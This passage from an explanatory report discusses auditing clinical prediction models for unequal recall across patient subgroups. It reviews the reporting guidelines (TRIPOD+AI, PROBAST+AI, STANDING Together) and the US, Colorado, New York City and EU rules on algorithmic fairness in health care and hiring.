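| Patients flagged | 11% | 38% |
| Recall | 20% | 69% |

Epic's model had much lower recall, but its threshold was also much higher and it flagged far fewer patients. The hospital was choosing between the tools as configured, and these figures show what each would have done. They do not show which model ranks patients better, and a comparison at equal numbers of flags would have been fairer.

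Neither model performed differently for men and women, but both had lower recall for Hispanic men whose recorded race was "Other". The team would have missed this gap if it had looked at sex and ethnicity only separately.

The team then presented the results to ten clinicians and surveyed them. All ten said that performance by subgroup would affect their decision to use a model, and nine said the same of calibration by subgroup. They most often named poor demographic data and difficulty accessing data as obstacles. An organisation that already records outcomes and has reliable data on its patients' race and address could probably audit a model in less time.

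### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three sets of guidance cover much of what an audit report on a medical model should contain. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report, PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging whether a study's methods are sound, and STANDING Together is a set of recommendations about the data.

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 main items, which they chose with the help of two surveys of researchers, clinicians, regulators and others. The items that matter most for a subgroup audit are these:

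| Item | Wording or content | What it means for the urban and rural report |
|---|---|---|
| 23a | "Report model performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups" | Results for urban and rural patients, with intervals |
| 20b | "Report any differences across key demographic groups" | Events and missing data for each group |
| 8a | Whether outcome assessment "is consistent across sociodemographic groups" | Whether records capture rural emergencies as fully as urban ones |
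| 12e | "Specify all measures and plots used (and their rationale)" | The reason for reporting recall, or for leaving it out |
| 15 | How the researchers chose any thresholds | The reason for 20% |

TRIPOD+AI does not require recall by group. Item 12e gives discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples of what to measure, and leaves the choice to the researchers. A study that reported only each group's AUC, with confidence intervals, would satisfy the wording of item 23a, so the weak report above would need little more than intervals to comply.

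Another gap is that Item 15 applies only to studies that develop a model. People who audit another team's model are evaluating it, so under the checklist, they don't have to justify the threshold.

Researchers also decide which subgroups are "key". Collins and colleagues give age, race or ethnicity, sex or gender, and socioeconomic status as examples in their definition of fairness. The guidance so covers poverty, but it does not mention rurality. They describe the checklist as a minimum, so an auditor can report more.

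Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge whether a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis could have produced misleading results. It can help a hospital decide how far to trust an audit, but it does not require anyone to publish recall for each group.

Under the STANDING Together recommendations, which deal with an earlier stage, people who assemble health data should document who is in the data and who is missing. People who use the data should identify in advance the groups at risk of harm, then check how the model performs for them. That is close to the planned comparisons in a good audit report, but the recommendations focus on data and groups and do not require recall as the measure.

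### American rules on health care models

The US rule closest to requiring a subgroup audit is in the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It covers health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals. The current text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), forbids these programmes to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, from a neural network to a paper flowchart.

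Since May 2025, these organisations have also had continuing duties to make "reasonable efforts" both to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six attributes and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

Neither duty applies to a model without such inputs, although the general ban still does. A hospital that only searched its models for a race variable would miss unequal error rates like those of the Indianapolis model, which did not use race. Recalibrating scores separately for Black and white patients adds race as an input, so both duties then apply to the model.

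The rule does not specify a performance measure or limit the gap between groups. It also does not mention rurality or poverty, so a 19-point shortfall in rural recall would matter under it only if the people affected also belonged disproportionately to a protected group. Enforcement is uncertain too. As the 2025 deadline approached, the American College of Radiology pointed to changed policy priorities, a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of several online resources that helped organisations comply.

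A second set of rules concerns the software that holds patient records. Hospitals need federally certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a rule finalized in late 2023 required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" describing how each predictive tool was built, validated and maintained. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says these include whether the tool uses demographic data or data on social circumstances. The attributes also covered validity and fairness, but developers could choose the measures, so the rule did not guarantee that they would report recall by group.

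The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that a new rule, HTI-5, removes the 31 attributes and the developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools. ONC, the federal office in charge, argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. In the text of the new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says developers will have more time for the needs of doctors and hospitals.

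Most of the public comments opposed removing the label. Some pointed out that its main readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside. This is a good objection, because a committee choosing between two models can use recall by race even if a doctor on a night shift has no use for it. Nonalgorithmic also notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves the nondiscrimination rule as their only federal safeguard.

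### Colorado, New York City and the European Union

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both requirements. Companies must still disclose their use of automated tools in important decisions about people and keep records. The state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

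The governor signed the new law in May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The annual assessments were the part of the old law most likely to make a company measure its errors by group. People who receive a disclosure learn that a model influenced a decision about them, but not how often the model is wrong about people in their group.

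New York City requires a numerical audit, but only of software that employers use for hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent audit from the past year before they use such a tool, and they must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects in each category of sex and race, and in each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one. The city sets no pass mark, but many people apply the traditional 80% rule, which Wilson and colleagues describe as treating a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as unfair.

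Selection rates are a poor substitute for recall. Suppose a health model flags 150 of 1,000 people in each of two groups, and each group has 100 true cases. If it catches 60 of the cases in one group and 30 in the other, the ratio of selection rates is 1.0, but recall is twice as high in the first group. A model can also fail the 80% rule when each score matches the patient's true risk. In the version of the urban and rural example with a lower rural base rate, the calibrated model flags 15% of urban patients and 6% of rural ones, a ratio of 0.4.

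The city has a practical reason for leaving out recall. An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so the auditor can't count the good candidates the tool missed. A health service doesn't have that reason, because it does find out which unflagged patients went into hospital.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring providers to report performance by group. It requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system will be used. It does not specify a measure of accuracy, so a provider might argue that a subgroup AUC is enough. An amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

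| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Results by group | Recall by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule | In force | No set report, but a ban on discrimination | Not required |
| US software certification | Disclosure duty ends on 28 December 2026 | Fairness measures of the developer's choice, until then | Not required |
| Colorado's new AI law | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | No annual impact assessment | Not required |
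| New York City hiring audits | In force | Selection rates by sex and race | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Accuracy for specific groups | Not named |

An organisation that wants recall by group therefore has to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to request them again with every model update. A hospital could attach a blank report table to the contract and require the developer to fill it in. The developer's figures would come from other hospitals' patients, so the hospital would still need the right to run the model silently on its own patients and complete the table again before anyone acts on a flag.
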